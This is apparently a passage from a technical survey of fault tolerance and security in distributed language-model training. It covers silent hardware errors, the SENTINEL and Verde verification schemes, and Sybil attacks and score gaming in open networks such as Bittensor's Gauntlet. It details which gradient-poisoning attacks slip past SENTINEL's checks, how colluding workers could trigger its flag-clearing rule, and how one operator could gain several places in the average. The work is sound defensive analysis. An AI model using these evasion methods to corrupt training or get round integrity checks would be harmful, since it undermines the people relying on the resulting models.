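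In a fixed pipeline, one crashed machine stops all the others. SWARM instead builds a temporary route for each batch. Coordinating programs called trainers look up which machines currently serve each stage and send the batch to one machine per stage. If a machine fails to respond, the trainer temporarily bans it and sends the batch to another at the same stage. Machines also move from stages with spare capacity to overloaded ones. Training continues as long as every stage has at least one working machine.

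SWARM's routing handles crash faults but does not check whether results are correct. It may even favour a dishonest machine, because trainers send more batches to machines that respond quickly, and a machine that returns zeros without computing anything would respond very quickly.

### Why averaging comes too late

Robust averaging compares updates that should be similar, such as the weight gradients of machines at the same stage. However, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) notes that such methods do not generalise to training in which each machine holds only part of the model. For example, three machines in a pipeline multiply their inputs by 1, 2 and 3 respectively. With an input of 1, the output is 6. The target is 5, and the loss is half the squared error. Now suppose machine 1 sends −1 instead of 1.

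| Machine | Normal output | Normal weight gradient | Output after the fault | Weight gradient after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (faulty) | 1 | 6 | −1 | 6, if it hides the fault |
| 2 (honest) | 2 | 3 | −2 | 33 |
| 3 (honest) | 6 | 2 | −6 | 22 |

The honest machines report weight gradients 11 times too large, while the faulty one can report an ordinary value. A robust rule at each stage would treat machines 2 and 3 as outliers, but not machine 1.

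Such a rule would still limit the damage if most batches avoided faulty machines. In a long pipeline, however, a few faulty machines can spoil most batches. If 6 per cent of the machines at each of 13 stages are faulty and each batch takes a random route, only 0.94¹³, or about 45 per cent, of batches avoid every faulty machine. Most weight gradients are then unreliable.

Averaging activations across machines at the same stage does not help, because those machines process different examples and their activations should differ. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023) observed that earlier work on keeping pipelines running considered only machine failures and neglected security risks.

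### Checking messages between stages

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, propose checking every message before the next stage uses it. The researchers work at Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralised training. Their system places trusted verifiers between stages. For each stage, a verifier keeps a moving average of the activations. The formula is the same as for worker momentum, but the new value at each step is the average activation from all the stage's workers. The verifier keeps a similar average for activation gradients. The main experiments use β = 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients, so the averages mostly reflect the last five to ten steps. The verifier compares each new message with the average from the previous step, using four measures:

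- the mean absolute difference
- the squared distance after rescaling both vectors to the same mean and spread
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the distributions of values along random directions
- the share of entries whose sign differs from the average's

For each measure, the verifier records recent distances from workers it considers honest. It flags a worker if the new distance differs from the median by at least k times the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The usual starting value of k is 1.5, and the verifier adjusts it to keep false alarms near a chosen rate. A worker is normally banned after five violations, but 100 consecutive clean steps cancel one of them. A deviation 100 times above the threshold leads to an immediate ban.

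The verifier that finds a suspicious message warns the later verifiers so that they don't blame honest workers downstream. They label any further anomalies in that batch "tainted by upstream" and leave them out of their averages. The batch continues through the pipeline, but in the backward pass the verifiers replace the affected gradients with their stored averages.

This replacement reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. In the toy pipeline, the usual gradient reaching machine 2 is 3. Machine 2 multiplies it by the corrupted input of −1 and gets a weight gradient of −3, which is much closer to the correct 3 than 33 was but has the wrong sign. Using a replacement gradient of zero instead would cancel the batch's effect on machine 2. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that zeros made training more stable when they added SENTINEL to SWARM.

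### Which attacks got through

The main experiments trained a language model of 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps, with 16 stages and eight workers per stage. A quarter of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious, but only a quarter of those became active at the same time. The table shows the final validation loss (lower is better) for some attacks on activations and activation gradients, and the percentage of malicious workers that SENTINEL caught.

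| Attack | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.82 | |
| Activations: all zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100 |
| Activations: values from 100 steps ago | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100 |
| Activations: noise within the usual spread | 7.68 | 3.83 | 100 |
| Gradients: values from 100 steps ago | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100 |
| Gradients: noise within the usual spread | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79 |
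| Gradients: all signs reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0 |
| Gradients: 1 per cent of signs reversed at random | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0 |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have ruined the model, usually within about seven steps. It missed every attack that reversed the signs of gradients, probably because gradients vary around zero. If the moving average is near 0 and the honest value is 0.3, a reversed value of −0.3 is about as far from the average, so the distance does not reveal the change.

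Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do little harm. The harm is small compared with that of the most destructive attacks, but one undetected attack raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99, which corresponds to a perplexity about 19 per cent higher. On another dataset, the same attack raised perplexity by about 24 per cent. The experiments did not cover backdoors, which might not change the loss at all.

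The paper reports consistently high F1 scores above 90 per cent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged workers that were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious workers that were flagged). On the dataset in the table, SENTINEL scored above 90 against 16 of the 24 individual attacks. When 37.5 per cent of workers used a mixture of attacks, its scores on three datasets were between 86.7 and 89.5.

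The largest model had 4 billion parameters and was trained with 176 workers. SENTINEL caught about 69 per cent of the attackers, with an F1 score of 79.6, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. The workers were simulated on eight graphics processors, so this run tested detection in a larger model but not the behaviour of a real network.

A separate test used SWARM on 128 cloud machines with 32 trainers acting as verifiers. SENTINEL banned no honest workers and kept training from diverging, though the test lasted only 2,500 steps. Its F1 score was 85.7 against gradient attacks and 80.0 against a mixture of gradient and activation attacks.

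The thresholds did not always transfer well. With a model of 1.2 billion parameters, SENTINEL missed all the workers that added random noise to activations or gradients. When attackers sent old activations, it caught them all, but its precision was only 37.5 per cent. Three of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious, so flagging every worker there would have given the same scores.

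### A gap in the guarantee

Dolatabadi and colleagues also give a theoretical limit on the harm an undetected attacker can do. If a share γ of a stage's workers is malicious, they state that the error in its average weight gradient is at most

γ G τ / (L(1 + γ))

Here τ is the detection threshold, L is an upper limit on how quickly the distance measure can change, and G is how much an error can grow through the later stages, calculated by multiplying the possible growth at each stage. If each of 12 later stages can enlarge an error by half, it can grow about 130-fold in total, so early stages need stricter thresholds.

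The proof does not establish this limit. It shows that a sufficiently small change to a message stays below the threshold, then assumes the converse, that any change below the threshold must be small. Reversed gradients are a counterexample, because changing 0.3 to −0.3 is a large change but leaves the distance from an average of zero unchanged. To establish the limit, the proof would need to show that every large change moves at least one of the four measures.

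### Trusted machines and honest majorities

SENTINEL relies on trusted verifiers. Every message passes through one, so a faulty verifier could alter the training signals or ban honest workers. Dolatabadi and colleagues expect the network's coordinator to run the verifiers, which means strangers can supply the workers but the network still depends on a central coordinator. Verifiers need no graphics processors, and they estimate that each one would cost $0.154 an hour, compared with $1.212 for a worker.

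The experiments also kept the first layer and the last two layers on honest machines, because a worker there could tamper with the training data or the labels. With 16 stages of eight workers, this means trusting 24 of the 128 workers. Only honest workers took part in the first 1,000 steps, a fifth of each main run. Starting the checks earlier caused many false alarms, because activations were still changing too quickly to set reliable thresholds.

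Fewer than half the workers at each stage may be malicious. An honest majority in the whole network does not ensure this, since attackers may gather at one stage by chance. With p stages and d workers per stage, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment keeps an honest majority everywhere, with probability at least 1 − ε, if the total number of malicious workers is at most

dp/2 − p √((d/2) ln(p/ε))

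For 16 stages of eight workers and 95 per cent confidence, the formula's limit on malicious workers is negative, so it gives no guarantee for the network in the main experiments. A direct calculation, however, allows about 9 per cent of workers to be malicious. If a quarter are malicious, the chance that at least one stage lacks an honest majority is about 86 per cent. The experiments avoided this problem by placing the same number of attackers at each attacked stage. With 100 workers per stage, the formula allows about a third of the network to be malicious.

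Collusion weakens SENTINEL even when most workers at each stage are honest. In one test, three of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious and used the same kind of subtle noise. SENTINEL remained effective when up to 60 per cent of the attackers colluded, but beyond that it flagged many more honest workers.

One safeguard could help colluding attackers. If more than half of a stage's remaining workers look abnormal at once, the verifier treats this as a natural change in training and clears the flags. Three attackers among eight workers would need only two false alarms against honest workers to trigger this rule.

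SWARM's random routing creates a further risk because many trainers send batches through an undetected attacker, whose errors may enter all their moving averages. The trainers could then flag every honest worker at that stage. In a fixed pipeline, the attacker would mainly affect the workers on its own route. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the risk in SWARM but leave investigating it to future work.

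SENTINEL also does not protect the averaging of weight gradients. A worker can pass on correct activations and then submit a false weight gradient, so the network needs a robust averaging rule as well. In a test with Krum, one such rule, SENTINEL's F1 score was 86.6 and the final loss was 3.87, so the two methods can work together.

### Doing the work twice

Recomputing a result can reveal errors that statistical checks miss. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe an earlier scheme by Lu and colleagues that gives every worker a duplicate to repeat its work. They credit it with a perfect F1 score, but at half the training speed of SENTINEL (6,483 tokens per second compared with 12,966).

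The perfect score assumes that two malicious workers never agree on a wrong answer. If a quarter of workers are malicious and the network pairs workers at random, about one pair in 16 will contain two malicious workers. A disagreement between two copies also doesn't reveal which one is wrong. A third copy could settle this by majority vote, but it would reduce the speed to a third.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, settle such disagreements with a referee that does very little computation. A client gives the same training program to two or more providers. If their final models differ, the referee looks for the first point where their calculations diverged. Suppose training took 8,000 steps and each provider saved 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps:

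- Each provider sends the referee a hash of each checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint of its contents.
- The referee finds the first pair of hashes that differ, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
- The providers repeat those steps and send hashes at intervals of 20, then repeat the disputed 20 and send a hash for each.
- Within the disputed step, they send hashes for each operation, such as a matrix multiplication.
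- The referee finds the first operation on which they differ, checks its inputs and, if necessary, repeats that operation.

The providers repeat only 420 steps, or about 5 per cent of the training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the 20 checkpoints take up several hundred gigabytes. The referee needs about a hundredth of the resources required to run the model.

If at least one provider is honest, the client gets the correct result, even if all the others collude. This is a much stronger guarantee than one that requires an honest majority. But if every provider returns the same wrong result, no dispute begins. Providers that share a data centre could also fail together. As with replicated servers, correct computation on poisoned data still gives a harmful model.

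The next table compares the methods, including cryptographic proofs of correct computation. The cost is relative to ordinary training without checks.

| Method | Total computation | When it finds an error | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL | Slightly more than 1 | Usually within seven steps, if at all | Trusted verifiers and an honest majority at each stage |
| Duplicate workers | 2 | As soon as the copies are compared | No matching wrong answers |
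| Verde with two providers | About 3 to 10 | After the providers report different results | One honest provider |
| Cryptographic proof | At least 10,000 | When someone checks the proof | No honest provider |

Verde's delay matters in a pipeline because some attacks ruin training within a few steps. Comparing hashes more often would shorten the delay, but hashing an 8-billion-parameter model and its optimiser state takes about 15 seconds. Verde is therefore better suited to auditing finished work than to stopping a bad activation before the next machine uses it.

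### Correct results that differ

Comparing hashes works only if honest machines produce exactly the same numbers, and different hardware often does not. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and the way they split them varies between processor models.

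*Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which the same computation returns 0 on an Nvidia L40S processor and 0.0020 on an Nvidia A100. Software can also affect the result, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that even repeated runs on the same platform can differ slightly. A hash changes completely when a single bit of its input changes, so two honest providers could appear to disagree. A referee that repeated the disputed operation on different hardware might then declare an honest provider dishonest.

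One solution is to allow only one type of processor, as *EigenAI* (2026) recommends for reproducible inference (running a trained model), but this would exclude many volunteers. Arun and colleagues instead wrote RepOps, a library that performs floating-point operations in the same order on every supported processor. RepOps can calculate different entries of a matrix product in parallel, but it does the additions within each entry in a fixed order.

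The fixed order slows the computation. For a model of about 1 billion parameters, training took 67 per cent longer on an A100 and 374 per cent longer on an older T4. With two providers, total computing time is therefore about 3.3 times the ordinary amount on the A100 and 9.5 times on the T4. RepOps also supports only 32-bit arithmetic, whereas much modern training uses lower precision to save time and memory.

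Arun and colleagues also discuss a method by Srivastava and colleagues that computes in 64-bit precision and rounds the results to 32 bits, which usually removes small differences. Providers record how they rounded borderline values, which takes about 18 megabytes per training step for a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Training takes only 20 to 40 per cent longer, but the method is not guaranteed to remove every difference.

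Another approach, *TAO* (2025), accepts small differences. It sets a tolerance for each operation in a neural network, based on theoretical limits on rounding error and measurements from permitted hardware, so processors don't all have to add in the same order. However, as with robust averaging, an attacker can hide a small change inside the tolerance. TAO was designed for inference, where such a change affects only one answer, but in training these errors can accumulate.

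None of these methods yet provides exact checks for a pipeline of volunteers' machines. RepOps guarantees matching results only when each provider runs the whole program on a single graphics processor. To extend it to pipelines with several workers per stage, developers would also have to hold constant how the machines divide the work and the order in which they combine their weight gradients. SWARM keeps both flexible so that training can continue when machines drop out.

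## What do ordinary hardware faults do to training?

Companies that train language models on their own machines mostly deal with accidental hardware faults. Some faults stop a machine, while others make it return wrong numbers. Engineers have become good at containing faults that stop a machine, but the same measures do little against wrong numbers.

### How often training stops

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The job stopped 466 times, and 419 of those stops were unexpected, about one every three hours. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which restates Meta's figures, hardware caused 78 per cent of the unexpected stops, including 30.1 per cent from GPUs and the links between them and 17.2 per cent from GPU memory. Meta attributed only six stops to silent data corruption. Automated recovery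 kept the job doing useful training more than 90 per cent of the time.

Later jobs have lost less time. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites 97 per cent effective training time for ByteDance over three months on 9,600 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 to 97 per cent for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Memory was the most common cause of interruptions in that job, at 22.9 per cent. Numerical errors and silent data corruption together caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5 per cent. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, but the investigations took several hours to several days.

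### Why larger jobs stop more often

In synchronous training, every GPU must finish a step before any can start the next, so one failure stops them all. Let p be the chance that a given GPU stops the job within an hour. If failures are independent, the chance that n GPUs get through the hour is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

and the average time between stops is 1/(np) hours. The Llama 3 figures imply that p is about 1 in 50,000, which means that each GPU stops the job about once in six years. The table applies this rate to jobs of different sizes.

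| GPUs | Average time between stops | Chance of an hour without a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 98 per cent |
| 16,000 | 3.1 hours | 73 per cent |
| 32,000 | 1.6 hours | 53 per cent |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 14 per cent |

Failure rates differ between clusters, so the formula cannot predict one cluster's rate from another's. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes Meta's figures of 7.9 hours between failures with 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours with 16,000. The larger job had about 16 times as many GPUs but failed only three times as often. Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, which is more often than the table implies. Failures are also not fully independent, since a few bad machines can cause many of them.

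Larger jobs also take longer to recover from each failure. The operator has to replace the broken machine, reconnect all the GPUs and reload a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The whole recovery took up to ten minutes at the larger size. A ten-minute recovery takes up about 6 per cent of the time if the job fails every three hours, and about 56 per cent if it fails every 18 minutes.

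Loading saved state faster does little to shorten recovery if reconnecting takes most of the time. *FailBench* (2026) compares two recovery methods whose restore times differ about ninefold. With an assumed 2 to 10 seconds added for reconnecting, the slower method's total recovery time was only 1 to 7 per cent longer.

### Restarting part of the job

Salpekar and colleagues reduce the disruption from a failure by dividing the GPUs into replica groups. Each group holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data, and the groups combine their gradients after every step. If a GPU fails, only its group restarts. The other groups repeat the interrupted step if necessary and then continue without the failed group.

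The repaired group catches up by copying the latest state from a working group while the other groups train the next step. It then contributes a gradient of zero to that step's total. Since it receives the same total as the others, it ends the step with the same model.

The researchers tested this once on about 98,000 GPUs, in 12 groups of 8,192. They killed one group and calculated an effective training time of 80 per cent, assuming a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute repair and three minutes during which all groups stall:

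(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 0.80

The paper prints 11/18, but only 11/12 gives the stated result. The three-minute figure is optimistic, because training in the test stalled for about three minutes after the failure and for another 100 seconds when the group rejoined. The researchers attribute 90 seconds of this to a bug and a power-control mechanism. They report fixes for both but had not repeated the test at full size. With the measured stalls, the result is just over 70 per cent, still far better than 44 per cent.

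Losing groups did not noticeably harm the model. In smaller tests with 256 GPUs, repeated failures made progress fluctuate, but the results returned to the level of uninterrupted training.

In DiLoCo-style training, the groups, or learners, depend on each other even less because they exchange parameters only occasionally. The coordinator in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* divides the model into 24 fragments and merges each fragment once every 24 steps. It needs only a minimum number of learners to report, so it can continue when some are absent. It may wait briefly for more learners if the wait doesn't delay any of them.

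The Google team simulated each chip failing once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, that means a failure every 26 seconds. The table shows the share of the cluster's time spent on useful work.

| Design | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, no training during repairs | 72 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Synchronous, reorganised around broken chips | 88 per cent | 58 per cent |
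| 8 learners | 98 per cent | 88 per cent |
| 16 learners | 99 per cent | 93 per cent |

Eight learners on 1.2 million chips do as well as one synchronous job on 150,000 chips, because each learner is itself a synchronous job of that size. The simulated chips fail about six times as often as the Llama 3 figures imply. The team used only thousands of real chips and reduced the data per step to imitate the loss of simulated chips. Models of 5 billion parameters trained this way scored about the same as those trained without failures, averaging 69.8 on text tests with eight learners and 70.1 with ordinary training.

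Other designs lack measurements on this scale. *SPARe* (2026) adds redundant work and reports a 40 to 50 per cent gain in training time, but the result comes from a simulation of 600,000 GPUs. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) replaces the coordinator with exchanges between peers, so a slow machine delays only its neighbours if the system can skip or reschedule failed exchanges.

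### How a wrong number enters the gradient

Silent data corruption usually starts in a processor's arithmetic circuits. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that error-correcting codes protect a GPU's memory but not these circuits. Defects in them often develop with age. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases, and 40 per cent appeared about a year after deployment. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

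A defective GPU may work correctly almost all the time. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 50 times on one such GPU, and only one run went wrong. They then repeated one faulty matrix multiplication 920,000 times. One output value should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The errors depended on the size of the inputs, so a GPU can pass a standard test and still fail on real training data.

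Such errors are rare on any one GPU but routine in a large cluster. Lei and colleagues detected 18 incidents on 13 GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar estimate from Google, of one every week or two while training Gemini.

In synchronous training, an error made before averaging reaches every machine within a single step, because they all apply the same average. The copies of the model remain identical, so comparing them does not reveal the error. Comparison can reveal an error made after averaging, such as when one machine miscalculates its own parameters, because its copy then differs from the others.

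Averaging makes small errors negligible, but a single flipped bit can produce an enormous error. Many models train with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight exponent bits. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that changing exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 2 to the power 2ʲ, while changing it from 1 to 0 divides by the same factor. A gradient of 0.001 becomes 0.256 if bit 3 flips and about 3.4 × 10³⁵ if bit 7 does. Averaging the second value over 16,000 machines would still leave an error of about 2 × 10³¹.

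Some hardware faults cause errors so large that they are easy to notice. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a training run in which one machine's faulty arithmetic raised the length of the overall gradient to about a million. Salpekar and colleagues traced another incident to 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

### Fifteen faulty machines

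Ma and colleagues measured smaller errors by training on real defective hardware. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, with every operation in a fixed order. The healthy machines all produced identical numbers, so any difference had to come from the defect.

The researchers studied the errors in three stages. First, they compared the outputs of each part of the network on a faulty and a healthy machine, replacing the faulty values with the healthy ones so that errors could not accumulate. Next, they let errors accumulate within one training step and compared the gradients, then reset the faulty machine's parameters before the next step. Finally, they let errors accumulate over a whole training run.

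Most errors were rare, and their frequency varied over time. Three machines made no errors in the first test, while the worst got 2.9 per cent of the values wrong in one type of calculation. Individual values could be wrong by a factor of more than 100, but the error in the overall gradient was at most 5.1 per cent of the correct gradient's length, and on most machines it never exceeded 2 per cent.

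During training from scratch, the loss on every faulty machine looked the same as on the healthy one, but the final parameters differed. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its parameters quickly drifted from the healthy machine's. The parameters drifted at similar rates on most machines, although some made errors millions of times as often as others. Ma and colleagues concluded that an error mainly nudges training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss determines how fast the paths separate.

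A different path through training need not lead to a worse model. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model of 7 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions. On a reading test called CosmosQA, the models from all but one of the faulty machines disagreed with the healthy machine's model on at most 6.2 per cent of answers. By comparison, shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7 per cent of answers.

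The exception was Node 6, whose model got every answer wrong. Its loss had jumped near the end of training, leaving no time to recover. Loss also jumped on two other machines, but earlier in training, and their models ended up normal. The table shows that Node 6 had not looked especially dangerous in the earlier tests.

| Machine | Wrong values in attention outputs | Largest gradient error | CosmosQA accuracy |
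|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | none | 90.8 per cent |
| Node 11 | 29 in a thousand | 5.1 per cent | 90.6 per cent |
| Node 10 | 5 in a thousand | 1.0 per cent | 90.0 per cent |
| Node 6 | 2 in a billion | 0.4 per cent | 0 per cent |

Operators therefore cannot judge a defect by how often it causes errors. The first column probably understates how often errors occur in normal use, because the comparisons slowed the machines and some defects appear only under heavy load.

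The experiments put the whole model on one faulty machine. In a large job, healthy machines would dilute small errors. If one of 100 copies of the model had a gradient error of 5 per cent, the average would be off by only about 0.05 per cent. But a large job also runs for much longer, so rare, huge errors have more chances to occur.

### Errors that fade and errors that last

Less visible errors can be more harmful than obvious ones. Xia and colleagues corrupted two small language models, with 124 and 135 million parameters, to see which errors persisted. They changed four random bits in each of 100,000 values at 1 per cent of training steps.

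Errors in most parts of the forward pass caused a large jump in the loss, which later steps largely corrected. Errors in the queries and keys caused only a modest jump but the largest difference at the end of the run. The model uses queries and keys to compute weights, which add up to 1, that determine how strongly it draws on each earlier word. A corrupted key therefore cannot make the output enormous, but it can direct attention to the wrong words, and the parameters then adapt to the wrong pattern. These runs lasted fewer than 1,000 steps after the first error, so some of the remaining damage might have faded with more training.

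Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, also observed short spikes and lasting changes. Some errors produced NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined result. Averaging cannot dilute NaN, because any sum that includes it is also NaN. A simple check can catch it, but Lei and colleagues found that most incidents in production did not trigger such checks.

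Even when engineers can see a spike, they may not know what caused it. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs that engineers started from the same checkpoint. At least six had sudden jumps in loss, at different steps, while others ran normally. A software bug would usually cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually confirmed that a GPU was defective.

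### Containing a crash and containing a wrong value

A crash is easy to contain because other machines notice that messages have stopped, but a wrong value is harder to notice because it arrives on time and in the right format. The table compares how far each kind of fault spreads in the three designs.

| Design | If a GPU stops | If a GPU produces a wrong gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synchronous | Every GPU stops until the job restarts | Every copy has the error after the same step |
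| Replica groups | One group restarts and the others pause for a few minutes | Every copy has the error after the same step |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | One learner drops out and the others continue | Other learners receive the error within about 26 steps |

Dividing training into replica groups does not stop wrong values from spreading, because the groups still combine their gradients at every step. Salpekar and colleagues treat a group as healthy if it has reached the latest step, and repaired groups copy their state from healthy ones. This test measures only progress, so a group that makes arithmetic errors without slowing down passes it.

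Infrequent synchronisation delays the spread of a wrong value but does not by itself make it smaller. Suppose a job trains 64 copies of a model. In synchronous training, averaging divides an error in one copy's gradient by 64. If the copies are instead grouped into eight learners of eight, averaging within the learner divides the error by eight, and a plain average of the learners divides it by eight again. The total reduction is the same unless the learner's own training has corrected or enlarged the error between the two averages.

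Decoupled DiLoCo averages the lengths and directions of the learners' updates separately. This limits how much one learner can change the direction of the combined update, but not how much it can increase the length. If seven learners send updates of length 1 and the eighth sends one of length 1,000, the average length is about 126.

The delay lets the coordinator compare learners' updates before merging them. With eight learners, it could use a median or another robust rule, and learners that train on random samples of the same text should send similar updates. But a robust rule needs several updates at once. The Google team usually let the coordinator proceed with a single learner, and without the extra waiting period it often merged one update at a time. If that update came from a faulty learner, the coordinator would have had no others to compare it with. Waiting for more learners allows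 this comparison but reduces the protection against slow or broken machines.

Restarting from a checkpoint repairs a crash completely, apart from the lost time. But if the job saved the checkpoint after a silent error, the restart brings the error back.

The other option is to catch a wrong value before it leaves the machine. Meta's engineers describe one such system in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). It repeats suspicious steps and compares the results from all the GPUs in a machine. If one GPU disagrees with all the others, the system removes the machine from service. When used before deployment, the check found more than twice as many cases of silent corruption as the manufacturer's tool.

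Several teams have also reduced the overhead of checking during training. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, runs every operation twice but adds only 3 to 14 per cent overhead, because it uses idle GPU time and calculations that training would repeat anyway. Their tests used up to 32 GPUs. Xia and colleagues repeat only the calculation of queries and keys and monitor the rest for unusual values, which adds 1.65 to 6.76 per cent.

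Lei and colleagues' system calculates checksums during training and repeats suspicious operations when a GPU would otherwise be idle. It ran on jobs with around 10,000 GPUs and slowed training by 0.86 per cent. Other tests found only one incident that it missed, but an error that escaped every test would not appear in that count.

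## What have open training networks shown?

In an open training network, strangers join with their own hardware and leave without notice. Since 2025, several such networks have trained language models over the internet. Their runs show that training can survive constant turnover but provide much less evidence about deliberate attacks.

### One party, many names

Every limit on f compares the number of faulty participants with the total, which assumes that each party is counted once. If registration is free, one attacker can register as many participants as it likes, which is called a Sybil attack. Adding 50 invented participants to 100 honest ones makes a third of the network faulty, which is enough to break the one-third bound. Adding 100 makes half of it faulty, which no rule that only compares updates can tolerate. The attacker can do this with one machine by uploading the same harmful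 update under 100 names.

Open networks therefore try to make names scarce or expensive. An organiser can keep an admission list and check who each participant is. A network can also require a stake, a deposit of tokens that determines how much influence its owner has, so that splitting a stake among ten names gains nothing. Or it can pay for useful work and ignore participants who do none, so that each name requires computing power. The fraction f becomes a share of the tokens under staking and a share of the accepted contributions under payment for work. An attacker with enough money can buy either kind of share.

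Stakes offer little protection if a few people hold most of the tokens. Bittensor is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain, and it pays participants in a token called TAO for AI work. It is divided into subnets, each devoted to one task, where validators score the other participants, called miners. The blockchain combines validators' scores using a median weighted by stake, so dishonest validators need about half the stake to control the result. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined all 64 subnets up to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held about 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets held a majority.

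Rewards also followed stake more closely than performance. Miners' rewards had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with stake in most subnets, but only 0.1 to 0.3 with performance. One person may own several wallets, so data on wallets only imperfectly represents people. Both researchers work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. Bittensor changed how it values subnets the day after their data ends.

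### How Gauntlet scores contributions

Gauntlet is a system on Bittensor that pays for useful training. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how it works. In each round, every participant, or peer, trains on its own data and uploads a compressed pseudo-gradient before a deadline. A validator then tests whether some of these contributions improve the model. If L(θ; D) is the loss of model θ on a sample of text D, the score of a contribution Δ is

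s(Δ, D) = L(θ; D) − L(θ − βΔ; D)

A positive score means that a small step in the direction of the contribution lowers the loss. The step size β is smaller than the one used in training, because larger steps made even good contributions look harmful and gave inconsistent rankings.

Scores vary widely from round to round, even for a peer that never changes its method. The validator therefore uses only the ranking of the tested peers in each round. It feeds that ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which maintains a rating for each peer across rounds. These ratings let the validator compare peers that it never tested in the same round.

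A loss test by itself would reward copying, since a copy lowers the loss as much as the original. Gauntlet therefore assigns each peer its own subset of data in each round. The validator compares the contribution's score on that subset with its score on random data, and updates a running value μ:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign(s(Δ, assigned) − s(Δ, random))

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly μ changes. A peer that trains on its assigned data should usually do better on it, so μ rises. If it does better 80 per cent of the time, μ settles around 0.6. A copied contribution comes from training on someone else's data, so it does better on the copier's assigned data about half the time, and μ stays near 0. The validator multiplies each peer's rating by μ to get the peer's overall score, so a copier scores close to zero however good the original was.

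The comparison requires some work for each name, but it does not limit an operator to one name. An operator with two names could train once on both assigned subsets and upload the result under each name. That takes about as much computation as two honest contributions and gives the operator two places in the average.

The validator also checks more peers with tests that need less compute. It looks for missing, late or badly formatted uploads, and each peer reports two values from every block of its parameters, which the validator compares with its own copy. Training moves each parameter by the same fixed amount per round, so the average difference shows roughly how many rounds behind the peer is. A peer more than three rounds behind fails. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it by about three quarters.

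Each peer is paid in proportion to the square of the amount by which its score exceeds the lowest score. If that amount grew in proportion to computing power, one peer with ten processors would earn 100 units, while ten peers with one processor each would earn 10 in total. This gives people who want money a reason not to split their hardware among several peers. It does not discourage an attacker who wants influence, because the 15 highest-scoring peers have equal weight in the average, and an attacker who controlled eight of them would have a majority.

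### What one accepted peer can do

Lidin and colleagues considered many of the robust methods in the research literature too slow or too resource-intensive. Gauntlet instead rescales every selected contribution to the same length, averages them and keeps only the sign of each entry in the average, so every parameter moves up or down by the same amount. The rescaling prevents an oversized contribution from having more influence than the others.

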